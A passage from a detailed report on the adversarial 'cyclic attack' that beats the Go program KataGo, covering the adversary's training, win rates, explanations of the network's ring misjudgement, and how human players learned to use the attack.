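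The patch may have been essential to finding anything more interesting, because an adversary that already wins nearly every game gains little from learning another method. Timbers and others, who had attacked AlphaZero with a similar search, did not patch their victim and try again. To one commenter who looked at an early version of their paper, their exploit also seemed to involve a misjudged pass at the end of the game. The commenter wondered whether they would have found the rings if they had got past that exploit. This is a guess from a brief description, but it would explain why two similar methods had such different results.

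### The second run

The second run used the same method with a much longer curriculum of 28 stages, in which every victim had the patch. The adversary first trained against 11 networks playing without search, beginning with a very early one as small as its own. It then faced the strongest 2022 network with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072 visits. In these later stages, the team required a higher win rate, 75 per cent, before the adversary could advance.

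After the success was public, Gleave recalled that the team had begun to doubt that the method could beat the patched KataGo, and had considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some of their graphics processors were otherwise idle. A few days later the adversary found a strategy that worked, and its win rate suddenly rose. If this account is accurate, the team could have concluded with a somewhat busier computing cluster that the patched KataGo was safe. Gleave gave no date or training step for the breakthrough, but it came no later than mid-December 2022, because Wu was by then adding positions from the run to KataGo's training.

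A strong Go player on the team later reconstructed how the adversary's play had developed during training. He took versions of the adversary saved at regular intervals and reviewed five random games by each version against each of four victims. Whenever the adversary beat a patched victim in these games, it won by capturing something important that the victim had misjudged.

Early in training, the adversary did well against the weakest network but improved only slowly against the others. Its wins came from various miscounted liberties, and the analyst could not see a consistent plan.

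By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable method and was regularly beating KataGo's strongest network, which was playing without search. The adversary gave up most of the board and led KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties. It then started many kos and left many single stones in atari around this group. KataGo failed to recognise that the group was running out of liberties. It often filled one of the last two itself to connect two of its groups, and the adversary then captured all the connected stones.

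The large group was sometimes a ring at this stage, but more often it was not. The method almost never worked against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Oddly, the adversary was now winning less often against the weakest network in the curriculum. This network played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the large group. The adversary also left so many stones in atari that the network could often rescue itself by making an obvious capture. The analyst did not think the network was any better at detecting the danger.

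From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly captured rings. It was very successful against networks without search, but it struggled against search for most of the next 230 million steps. The analyst thought its traps were too shallow. In many of them, KataGo could still save the ring until a move or two before the capture, and a search with thousands of visits easily looks that far ahead. The attacks that worked against 4,096 visits left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. At nearly 500 million steps, the adversary began to set deeper traps regularly, and its win rate against searching victims rose quickly.

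With five games for each pairing, this account is reliable only in outline, and its explanations are one expert's judgement. But the order of events fits the training curriculum. A trap that works one move before the capture is good enough against victims without search, so the adversary did not need deeper traps until it faced victims that used search.

### Win rates and cost

The reported win rates rose from one version of the paper to the next because the team kept training the adversary against victims with more search. An earlier adversary, trained for 498 million steps against victims with at most 256 visits, won 73 per cent of its games against the patched network with 2,048 visits. The table shows version 4's results for an adversary with 545 million training steps and 600 visits a move.

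| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against patched KataGo | Wins against unpatched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1,000,000 | – | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | – | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so it was not exploiting a fault in the patch. This is the most important comparison in the table, given what had happened with seki.

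The scoring objection does not apply to these wins, because the adversary captures a large group and KataGo would have lost under human rules as well. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary wins by 47.5 to 133.5 points in all but two of them, which it loses by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The losses are large because the adversary gives away most of the board to set up the capture and has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

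The figures for one million and ten million visits are less certain than the others. They come from at most 50 games each, so the 72 per cent could be more than ten points too high or too low by chance. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the team also let KataGo examine many positions in parallel, with up to 1,024 search threads, which tends to make it slightly weaker for the same number of visits. Even allowing for both problems, KataGo would still lose many of its games at ten million visits, a level of search that hardly anyone could use because it takes more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

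The whole second run took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate was at most about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. They put KataGo's total at no less than 15,881 GPU-days. The project recorded 6,730 GPU-days for the training on private hardware, and Wang and colleagues assumed that the later data from volunteers took at least as much compute per position.

Most of the compute used to train the adversary went into the victim's search. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's 57 million, but each game takes more compute when the victim uses more visits. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for 750 GPU-days, won 65 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and another, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94 per cent. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points to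 that win rate and went mainly into games against victims that used far more search.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The results so far could in principle have come from an error in KataGo's code. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the adversary play Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which other developers had written and trained separately. They did not train the adversary further, and its search still predicted replies with KataGo's network instead of the new opponents' networks.

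The team gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against a KataGo limited to 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 per cent).

The numbers are small, but an opponent that loses to novices would normally win no games against such programs, and even the best professionals almost never beat them. An error only in KataGo's code cannot explain the results.

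The other two programs may not have been much safer than KataGo, despite the low win rates against them. Adversaries of this kind are closely fitted to the network they trained against, even among versions of KataGo. The pass adversary, for example, eventually won nearly every game against the newest KataGo network but only about 22 per cent against the one it had started with. An adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF might have done far better, but the team did not report training one.

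## How the cyclic attack works and why KataGo misses it

The adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that several Go programs share a weakness in how their networks evaluate a ring of stones.

### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6 dan amateur, analysed a game that Wang and colleagues present as typical. The adversary played White against KataGo, which had the patch against early passing and used 1,600 visits per move.

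The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo already estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. The estimate was fair, since a strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgement this group was dead. The adversary builds a group like this in game after game. Elsewhere on the board it played low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and left the centre to KataGo. The team suspects this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer when the adversary plays there.

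From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones to start an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left. Meanwhile, those stones linked up into a ring around the adversary's small group, with the adversary's new stones outside.

A dead group stays dead only while the stones around it are safe, and this ring of stones wasn't safe. The adversary could fill the ring's liberties one by one unless KataGo defended it.

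Move 189 was KataGo's last chance to save the ring. It had straightforward moves that would have done so and kept a huge lead, and Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found one, but KataGo played elsewhere. (The written analysis attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so it must have been KataGo's.) The game went on for another 109 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

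### How the attack fails

Pelrine also looked at games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the ring was complete or one stone short. The adversary can therefore reliably get KataGo to form the ring, but has difficulty with what comes afterwards.

In four of ten games that the adversary lost, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes came from the adversary's search, which models KataGo as playing without search. When it predicts that KataGo won't defend the ring, capturing immediately has no advantage over capturing later. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, or be too weak at Go to complete the capture.

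In the other six games KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. It may have detected the danger, or it may have saved the ring by accident, because a program also plays moves like these to wrap up a game it is winning easily.

Chance may explain why the adversary did so much worse against other programs. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's summary for a general audience, an experienced Go player wrote that all current neural-network programs badly misjudge the same final positions. The programs differ in which of several almost equally good moves they choose along the way. The adversary has in effect memorised KataGo's choices, and a different program may ruin the trap by chance, without detecting it. According to the same player, the adversary often blunders several times even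 after reaching a winning position. It never learned that these moves were mistakes, because KataGo did not punish them.

The attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but it sets up rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### Confidence until the last move

In games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then KataGo's position has usually been lost for several moves.

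Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's predictions over many games, using the same logarithmic penalty used to train KataGo. In games the adversary won, the error was far higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game. It fell close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. *Adversarial policies in Go* follows one in which KataGo used 4,096 visits and the adversary captured the ring at move 273:

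| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The players were fighting a ko during these moves, so each side was making threats that the other had to answer, and every exchange delayed the capture by two moves. KataGo's search probably found the capture when it was close enough and missed it again when a few more exchanges put it further off. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less extreme.

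These swings suggest that KataGo evaluates the capture correctly once its search reaches it. The error is in how the network evaluates the ring before then.

### Wu's explanation

Wu set out his explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It starts from the design of the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it processes the board in layers of small filters. At each layer, a filter computes new numbers for a point from the numbers at that point and its eight immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves only one point at a time, and Wu compared the process to a game of telephone. (KataGo also computes some averages over the whole board, but an average does not show which group a liberty belongs to.)

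A large group may stretch across half the board, so no single filter can count its liberties, and the network has to combine local counts. Wu thought training would most naturally lead the network to pass running totals along the connected stones in each direction. If the stones east of a given stone have three liberties between them, and the stone itself has one, the network passes a total of four to the west.

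A toy example shows how this method works and how it fails. Three of eight linked stones have one liberty each, and the other five have none. No two stones share a liberty, so the correct count is three. At every step, each stone's new total is its own liberties plus its left-hand neighbour's total from the previous step.

If the stones form an open chain, the stone at the left-hand end has no neighbour on its left, so it contributes only its own liberties. After eight steps the total at the right-hand end is three, and further steps don't change it. A second set of totals travels in the opposite direction and reaches three at the left-hand end. For a stone in the middle, the network adds the totals from both sides to the stone's own liberties and again gets three.

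When the two ends are joined, every stone has a left-hand neighbour, so the totals keep moving around the loop and the same three liberties are added again on every lap.

| Steps | Open chain: total at the right-hand end | Ring: total at every stone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 9 |

After 24 steps the totals have gone round the ring three times in each direction, and each direction's total is nine liberties. Adding the two totals gives the right answer in a chain, but here it gives 17 or 18. Always stopping after eight steps would not fix this, because a longer chain needs more steps and a shorter ring needs fewer.

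The method works for any group without a loop, however complicated its branching. It fails on a loop because a total doesn't record which stones it has already passed through.

The example is far smaller than the rings in the attack. On a real board, a connected ring of eight stones surrounds a single point, and Wu did not expect rings of that size to cause trouble. A few of the network's layers are enough to cover the whole shape. The shape also occurs constantly in normal games, and the network has to recognise it to count eyes.

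Wu later explained the same idea by comparing two concepts that the network could have learned. The correct one is the set of all empty points next to the group. The other is a sum that starts at one stone and moves to its neighbours without turning straight back, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The set is more elegant mathematically, but the sum is easier to compute because it requires no record of the points already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a routine to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places it has visited, so the routine works only until it meets a loop.

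Training did little to push KataGo towards the better method. Large rings are so rare that, by Wu's estimate, the simpler count is right in more than 99.9 per cent of games. A correct count would also take up capacity that the network can use for something else.

Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that small filters and a shortage of examples were the main reason for the error, even if he had some of the details wrong. He acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that the network had learned the faulty sum.

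### Doubts about the explanation

The forum poster doubted that Wu's idea could be the full explanation. KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties, so the poster did not see why such liberties should defeat it here.

Wu replied that this counted in favour of his explanation. KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the failure must depend on the ring. He had compared positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo misjudged the surrounding group when it formed a closed loop, but judged the position correctly when he broke the loop and kept the inner group shut in. The results were the same whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group.

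Wu's comparisons are good evidence of which positions cause the error, but much weaker evidence that the network counts liberties repeatedly. Any other explanation in which loops confuse the network would predict the same results.

A simple miscount cannot explain KataGo's confidence just before the capture, a problem the forum author did not raise. In the last few moves, the ring has at most three liberties, few enough for KataGo's input to include the correct count. Yet KataGo often remains more than 99 per cent confident until one move before the end. The network may give its own inflated count more weight than the correct one, or it may have some other reason to treat the ring as alive, such as detecting eyes that are not there.

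Wu's explanation has some support from other programs. He found that MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, badly misjudges rings, as Leela Zero and ELF do. They all use convolutional networks, but they also all learned from self-play, in which large rings are rare, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network design from the effect of the training.

The team tested whether convolutions were to blame by training networks with larger filters, which take in more of the board at once. One of the researchers reported in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that this did not help. He considered it only weak evidence against the role of convolutions, because a network with larger filters may still rely mostly on local patterns, and because the team had trained these networks on old KataGo games, which presumably contained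 as few large rings as before. Tseng and colleagues later found that a program with no convolutional backbone also loses to cyclic attacks, so small filters cannot be the only cause.

### Changing one or two stones

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the ring more carefully with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one hand-built pair, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones completes or breaks the ring. The swap does not change the score, the liberties of any group, which groups are alive, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards very differently.

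Another pair came from a game that a member of the team had played against KataGo. They changed the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and did not affect who was winning, but it again changed KataGo's evaluation dramatically.

This comparison is the best evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Kos, strange openings and dozens of misplaced stones could also confuse KataGo in an ordinary game, but they are the same in both versions of a position, so they cannot explain why KataGo judges only one version correctly.

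Pelrine found that KataGo also misjudges some rings that still have a stone missing, including the one in the game described above. This is puzzling given the edits, because if the network needs an unbroken line of stones to pass its totals around the ring, a gap should prevent the mistake. The network may treat stones as connected when their owner can always link them, as human players do. An enemy stone would then break the ring, but a gap that KataGo can fill would not.

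### What changes inside the network

The team then looked for the error inside the network. Each layer of the 2022 network they examined has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The team compared the activations for a position containing a ring with those for the same position with the ring broken, and could see which channels respond to the difference.

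The team found little of interest in the early layers. But at layer 26, two or three channels changed strongly across the whole board, not just around the ring. The team labelled the two clearest M4 and K15, after their positions in a picture of all 256 channels.

| Position | Edit | Change in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, ring dead | Swap the colours of two stones | Strong |
| From a human's game, ring dead | Change the colour of one stone | Strong |
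| Based on an adversary's game, ring alive | Move one stone by one point | Clear but fainter |
| Same game, ring already broken | Change the latest move, ring stays broken | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control, showing that M4 and K15 don't react to just any small edit. The team guesses that the change is fainter in the living ring because the ring is safe anyway, so KataGo's mistake about it matters less.

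The team also gave the same ring position to nine versions of the network from different points in its training, and compared each with the 2022 network that the adversary had learned to beat. KataGo's developers had trained the last two versions on some positions with rings, and these versions judged some rings better. The nine versions were spaced roughly evenly in training, so the comparison shows how much a network changes over a similar amount of training with and without ring positions.

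All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The newest one then diverged from the others, slowly at first and more sharply from around layers 16 to 22. At layer 26 it differed from the 2022 network mainly in M4 and K15. So training on rings changed the same channels that change when someone breaks the ring.

The experiment does not show that the faulty count takes place in these channels. Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since the versions already differ several layers earlier. An error in those earlier layers would affect every layer after them, so M4 and K15 may only be where the effects are easiest to see.

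The pattern would fit channels that carry a conclusion, such as which player is ahead. That kind of number would apply to the whole board and change most when the ring decides the game. The signs of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, which would make sense if the channels describe the game from that player's point of view. This reading is speculative, but if it is right, M4 and K15 change because KataGo has misjudged the ring, and studying them would reveal little about how the misjudgment happens.

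The team measured the channels without changing them. Researchers could next show the network a ring, replace the activations in M4 and K15 with those from the broken version of the ring, and see whether the evaluation becomes correct. If it did, that would mean the error passes through these channels. To find out where the error starts, they would have to repeat the experiment at earlier layers and trace the count itself.

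The team said in 2023 that it planned to do more work of this kind, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the error through KataGo's network. The closest work on a Go program is still *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which examined how Leela Zero reads ladders. In the discussion of the forum post, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network wrote that a rough account of the cyclic attack was probably not that hard to get. She added that a group studying a related problem with counting liberties had not got very far.

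*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a very different system, a language model that answers questions about Go positions. The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move put a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6 per cent of pairs, and in 58.1 per cent it called the move atari both times. It seems to recognise groups that are short of liberties without reliably working out whether exactly one is left. A system can therefore respond to the usual signs of danger without counting correctly, but this result is not evidence about what happens in KataGo.

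### Why search does not rescue KataGo

Once the search follows a line as far as the capture, it no longer needs the network to evaluate the ring. But reaching the capture is difficult because the same network guides the search.

As long as the network rates the ring as safe, a move that abandons the ring looks about as good as one that saves it. To find that abandoning it loses, KataGo's search must follow the adversary's moves until the capture is close enough for the network to recognise. But attacking a safe group wastes time, so the policy network is likely to give those moves very low probabilities.

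Suppose, hypothetically, that the adversary needs four more moves to capture the ring and the policy network gives each a probability of 1 per cent. When all moves look equally good, KataGo's search formula divides the visits roughly in proportion to the policy, so even if KataGo's own replies are certain, only one visit in a hundred million will follow the whole sequence. A search with a million visits would almost certainly miss the capture, while one with a billion would reach it about ten times. In a real game the probabilities probably rise as the ring runs short of liberties, but a few unlikely moves in a row are enough to make even a very large search miss a capture.

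A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about later attacks on KataGo, suggested a similar explanation for some of those attacks. The disaster may be too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and the network may then rate the relevant moves so low that the search needs an enormous number of visits to find them.

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but that alone does not show that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. More search also makes the adversary's predictions of KataGo's moves less accurate, and it might lead KataGo to form fewer rings without judging them any better.

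Wang and colleagues therefore tested fixed positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move, and their Go expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. He chose positions with a clear difference between right and wrong moves. The team then gave KataGo more visits.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
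| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

KataGo still chose a losing move in one of the two remaining positions, and in the other it chose a move that only postponed the decision. Search therefore improves KataGo's judgement, and 500,000 visits is practical for someone analysing a single position.

However, these games came from the earlier adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits, and the final one set deeper traps. In 25 wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, there were on average 6.4 moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture. In 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

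In six of the 25 games with less search, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came three moves before it. KataGo solved five of those six positions with 500,000 visits, and the sixth with 2.5 million. The shortest trap that worked against ten million visits took five moves. The two extra moves matter because the number of possible lines multiplies with every move.

The most demanding test used five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost to the adversary while using a million visits a move. The team again went back to KataGo's last chance to win and gave KataGo a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five positions.

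This is consistent with the earlier result, in which about 300 times the original search fixed eight positions out of ten. KataGo had already failed on the new positions with a million visits, so they were bound to be harder. Five positions are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if a billion visits solved 45 per cent of such positions, KataGo would fail on all five about one time in twenty. But a billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. On a powerful home computer, KataGo would need more than four days to choose one move with that much search.

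## 2023: people learn the attack, and why none had found it

People can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's game records and used it to beat several programs that even professionals normally cannot beat. The *Financial Times* (2023) first reported this in February of that year. By then at least one much weaker player had also won with the attack. The players had not become stronger, so something other than a lack of skill must explain why nobody had done this before.

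### Pelrine's games

Pelrine's most frequent opponent was JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. It was ranked 9 dan on KGS and was the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions for human players. In the other game he captured the ring, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win. Because they played only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as about 68 per cent, which would still be extraordinary.

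He also gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues note that a professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer.

*Human games*, a page of the project's website, lists his other results.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
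| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won every game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

KataGo needs only about a hundred visits to play at a superhuman level, so 100,000 is far more than enough. The network in that game was also newer than the one the adversary had learned to beat. Wu had trained it for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as the older one. One published win at each of the highest settings shows that a person can win at those settings, but not how often.

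Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method in three steps. He builds a small group where the program will surround it, which produces the ring. He then surrounds the ring, and finally secures its capture before the program detects the danger. Throughout, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, which he failed to do in his one loss to JBXKata005.

In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had his inner group in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to complete the ring by filling its gap, and it did so. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board, and it resigned.

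The game against Leela Zero was riskier. At one point Pelrine could have connected his stones safely, but he chose a more ambitious move to complete the encirclement. Even after he succeeded, Leela Zero could have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not, and it resigned at move 199.

With nine handicap stones, the program had Pelrine's inner group surrounded from the start, which made the group harder to set up. His encirclement had many weak points, and JBXKata005 could easily have survived by making a living group inside it or capturing important stones, but it missed every chance.

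### What "amateur" means here

The *Financial Times* reported that Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking. That agrees with his rank of 6 dan, since the amateur scale ends at about 7 dan. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also puts him at 6 dan, based on what appears to be his entry in an American database of Go results, and compares him to an international master in chess. Pelrine is not a professional, but few Go players become as strong.

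The same explainer gives a recipe that follows the steps of Pelrine's games, but warns readers that they probably could not beat KataGo themselves. It adds that the outer stones do not have to be alive, as long as the program can't break through them, and that the attacker should start filling liberties even if counting suggests that the race is lost. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending, but it sometimes makes a real threat, which the attacker has to recognize and answer.

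Pelrine described the method as "not completely trivial" to learn but "not super-difficult", according to Mezha.Media. But he is a 6 dan player, and even he lost three of nine games to Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

Defending against the attack is far easier than carrying it out. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine said that a human opponent would easily spot the manoeuvre. Tseng and colleagues add that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against it. The attacker has to play dozens of accurate moves and keep the ring enclosed throughout, while the defender only has to notice in time that a large group is running out of liberties, and then connect it to safety or capture some of the surrounding stones.

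### Other players copy the method

Go players were already discussing the new attack on 30 November 2022, before the second version of the paper came out in January 2023. Their discussion was in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum that began as a discussion of the pass attack. The thread records what happened when ordinary players first saw the games.

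One member summarized the method as surrounding KataGo's ring from inside and outside, after which KataGo would not defend it. Someone asked whether it was really so easy and was told that getting KataGo to build the ring was a different question. Another member experimented briefly and got a KataGo bot to let a large group die, but lost the game by paying too little attention to the rest of the board.

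*Potential rank inflation on OGS* records that, later in the discussion, a member announced a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts (roughly equal to visits, as a measure of search) a move. This is probably the win mentioned in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread that forum member RobertJasiek started in February 2023. Someone there recalled that a 5 kyu player had reported beating KataGo in this way two months earlier, and linked to the Online Go Server discussion.

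A 5 kyu player is an ordinary club player, about ten ranks below Pelrine. This player's opponent was also weaker than Pelrine's. If the bot used a network like the strongest one of 2022, a straight line between the published estimates for 8 and 512 visits would put its rating with 50 visits at about 3,700. That is somewhat below the best human but still the level of a very strong professional. Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI* reported that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness. This win supports that claim for a program with little search, but it does not show that a 5 kyu player could have beaten JBXKata005 or a program with 100,000 visits.

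It is uncertain which person first won with the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* dates Pelrine's victory over KataGo to 2022 but gives no month, and the 5 kyu player won around December of that year.

Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team have reproduced the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another program built on AlphaZero's method, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. A member of the team, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed to someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo in games with a nine-stone handicap. A video by the same person showed ring positions that FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, evaluated incorrectly.

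Most reports of these replications don't include the number of games played, and people are less likely to post a failed attempt than a win. The replications are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Pelrine or on KataGo, but they don't show much about how reliably an average player can use it.

### The adversary against people

The program people learned the attack from is a very weak player. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, played two games against the strongest cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time.

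The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, where anyone could play it, for a month under the name Adversary0. It played over 2,300 games, and its rank settled at about 17 kyu, 25 ranks below JBXKata005 on the same server. Some of its opponents were other people's bots, which were also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so its rank may overstate how well it did against humans.

A member of the team used ratings to illustrate the contradiction. The adversary won only 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo, but a player with that win rate against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, which is in the world's top 250. ELF is stronger than any human, so the adversary's rating should be even higher, yet it loses to beginners.

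The adversary may have lost to people partly because its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, because the adversary's method works much less well against networks other than the one it trained on, but they did not test this. The main obstacle would have remained even with a better model, because people usually notice when someone is about to capture a large group of their stones, and the adversary loses without that capture.

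*Champion Model Is No Go*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a novice beat the adversary but could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's strategy. According to the article, this suggests that the strategy mattered less than exploiting specific flaws in KataGo. Pelrine's results contradict this for the cyclic attack. He played different moves against different programs, so he had copied the strategy itself. A novice who fails with it may be too weak to keep the ring enclosed.

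### Did a person or a computer beat KataGo?

The press disagreed about how much credit Pelrine deserved. The *Financial Times* called the result a human victory but explained that another computer had found the flaw. Engadget mentioned the computer's help in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* suggested that the computer's role could tarnish the triumph.

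Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* debated this more carefully. One thought the post's framing was misleading. In his view, a training program had found a strategy that beats KataGo, using considerable computing power, and humans were able to carry it out. He imagined someone with unlimited access to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who queries it millions of times until they find a weakness. If that person then beat Carlsen, the commenter thought it would be unclear who deserved credit for the win.

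The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers. A player who finds the refutation of an opening with an engine, from a friend or in a book still wins the game, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't. He also argued that nobody can memorise all the positions that might come up, so a computer can only teach a person ideas general enough to apply to new positions, and playing well consists of learning and applying such ideas. He accepted that if the computer had discovered a few absurd opening moves that made Carlsen play at random, following them would not count as beating him.

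The cyclic attack is well short of that limit. Pelrine had to work out a method from game records, adapt it to a board with nine enemy stones, and decide when to take risks. His results against Leela Zero are the best evidence that he understood the attack and was not just relaying the adversary's moves. The adversary, which had not trained against Leela Zero, won only 8 of 132 games against it, while Pelrine won 6 of 9. The comparison is imperfect, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in those nine games, but Pelrine also beat it when it used 100,000.

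Pelrine won the games, but his wins are not evidence that a person could have discovered the attack.

### Why nobody found it first

Some players had already found tricks like the pass attack. A former moderator wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that, a couple of years before the paper, a cheater on the server had found a way to make a bot pass too early and had used it from several accounts. A second person had started to copy the trick by the time the moderator shut the bots down. Another forum member claimed to have discovered the same trick against Leela Zero more than a year earlier.

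No similar story about the cyclic attack seems to be known. There are several plausible explanations for why players never tried it, but nobody appears to have asked them, so each explanation combines recorded facts with guesses about how people behaved.

#### Rings are rare

Wu estimates, from experience rather than a count, that large rings in possible danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He added that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, and that Go commentators usually treat it as news. Even at one in a thousand, someone who plays 300 games a year would see such a ring about once every three years.

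According to a member quoted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu usually took the positions he added to KataGo's training from professional games in which a human had found a better move than the program. This method can only reveal mistakes in the kinds of positions that professionals reach, so it was likely to miss weaknesses in rare ones.

Rarity can only be part of the explanation. A million games would still contain up to a thousand of these rings, and people play far more than that online. Wu also recalled in RobertJasiek's thread that the misjudgement of rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. Rarity helps explain why few people knew about it and why those who did could regard it as a curiosity, but not why none of them tried to create a ring on purpose.

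#### The plan looks hopeless until it works

A player who tried the attack without knowing that it works would have had little encouragement. In the typical game that Pelrine analysed, the adversary was losing by any normal standard until move 189. Until then, a human attacker would have had a dead group in the opponent's area and no compensation for it.

KataGo's evaluation would have made the attack harder to find. Anyone who used the program to check the plan would have seen it rated as failing until shortly before the capture. Someone reviewing an ordinary game that happened to contain a ring would also have seen no sign of a problem. To find KataGo's mistake, a player would have had to trust their own reading over that of a superhuman program.

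KataGo's misplaced confidence is well documented, but its effect on players is an inference. The 2022 forum thread gives that inference some support. One member who already knew the idea tried it quickly, killed a large group, and still lost. Someone who had thought of the idea independently might have given up after a few such games.

The adversary could fail far more often than a person could. It played about half a million games, roughly half of its training run, before it relied mainly on rings. A person playing ten games a day would need about 137 years to play that many. The adversary also trained against increasingly strong opponents, which let it improve in small steps. People could have practised against weak settings too, but they had no reason to expect that a trick that worked there would work against a strong one.

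#### People used KataGo as a teacher

One member of the Online Go Server forum said he reviewed his games with a small KataGo network that he had installed in February 2020. He had never updated it, because it found 95 to 99 per cent of his mistakes with fewer than ten playouts a move. He had never come across positions like those in the thread, and he considered his old version more reliable than a high-ranking amateur.

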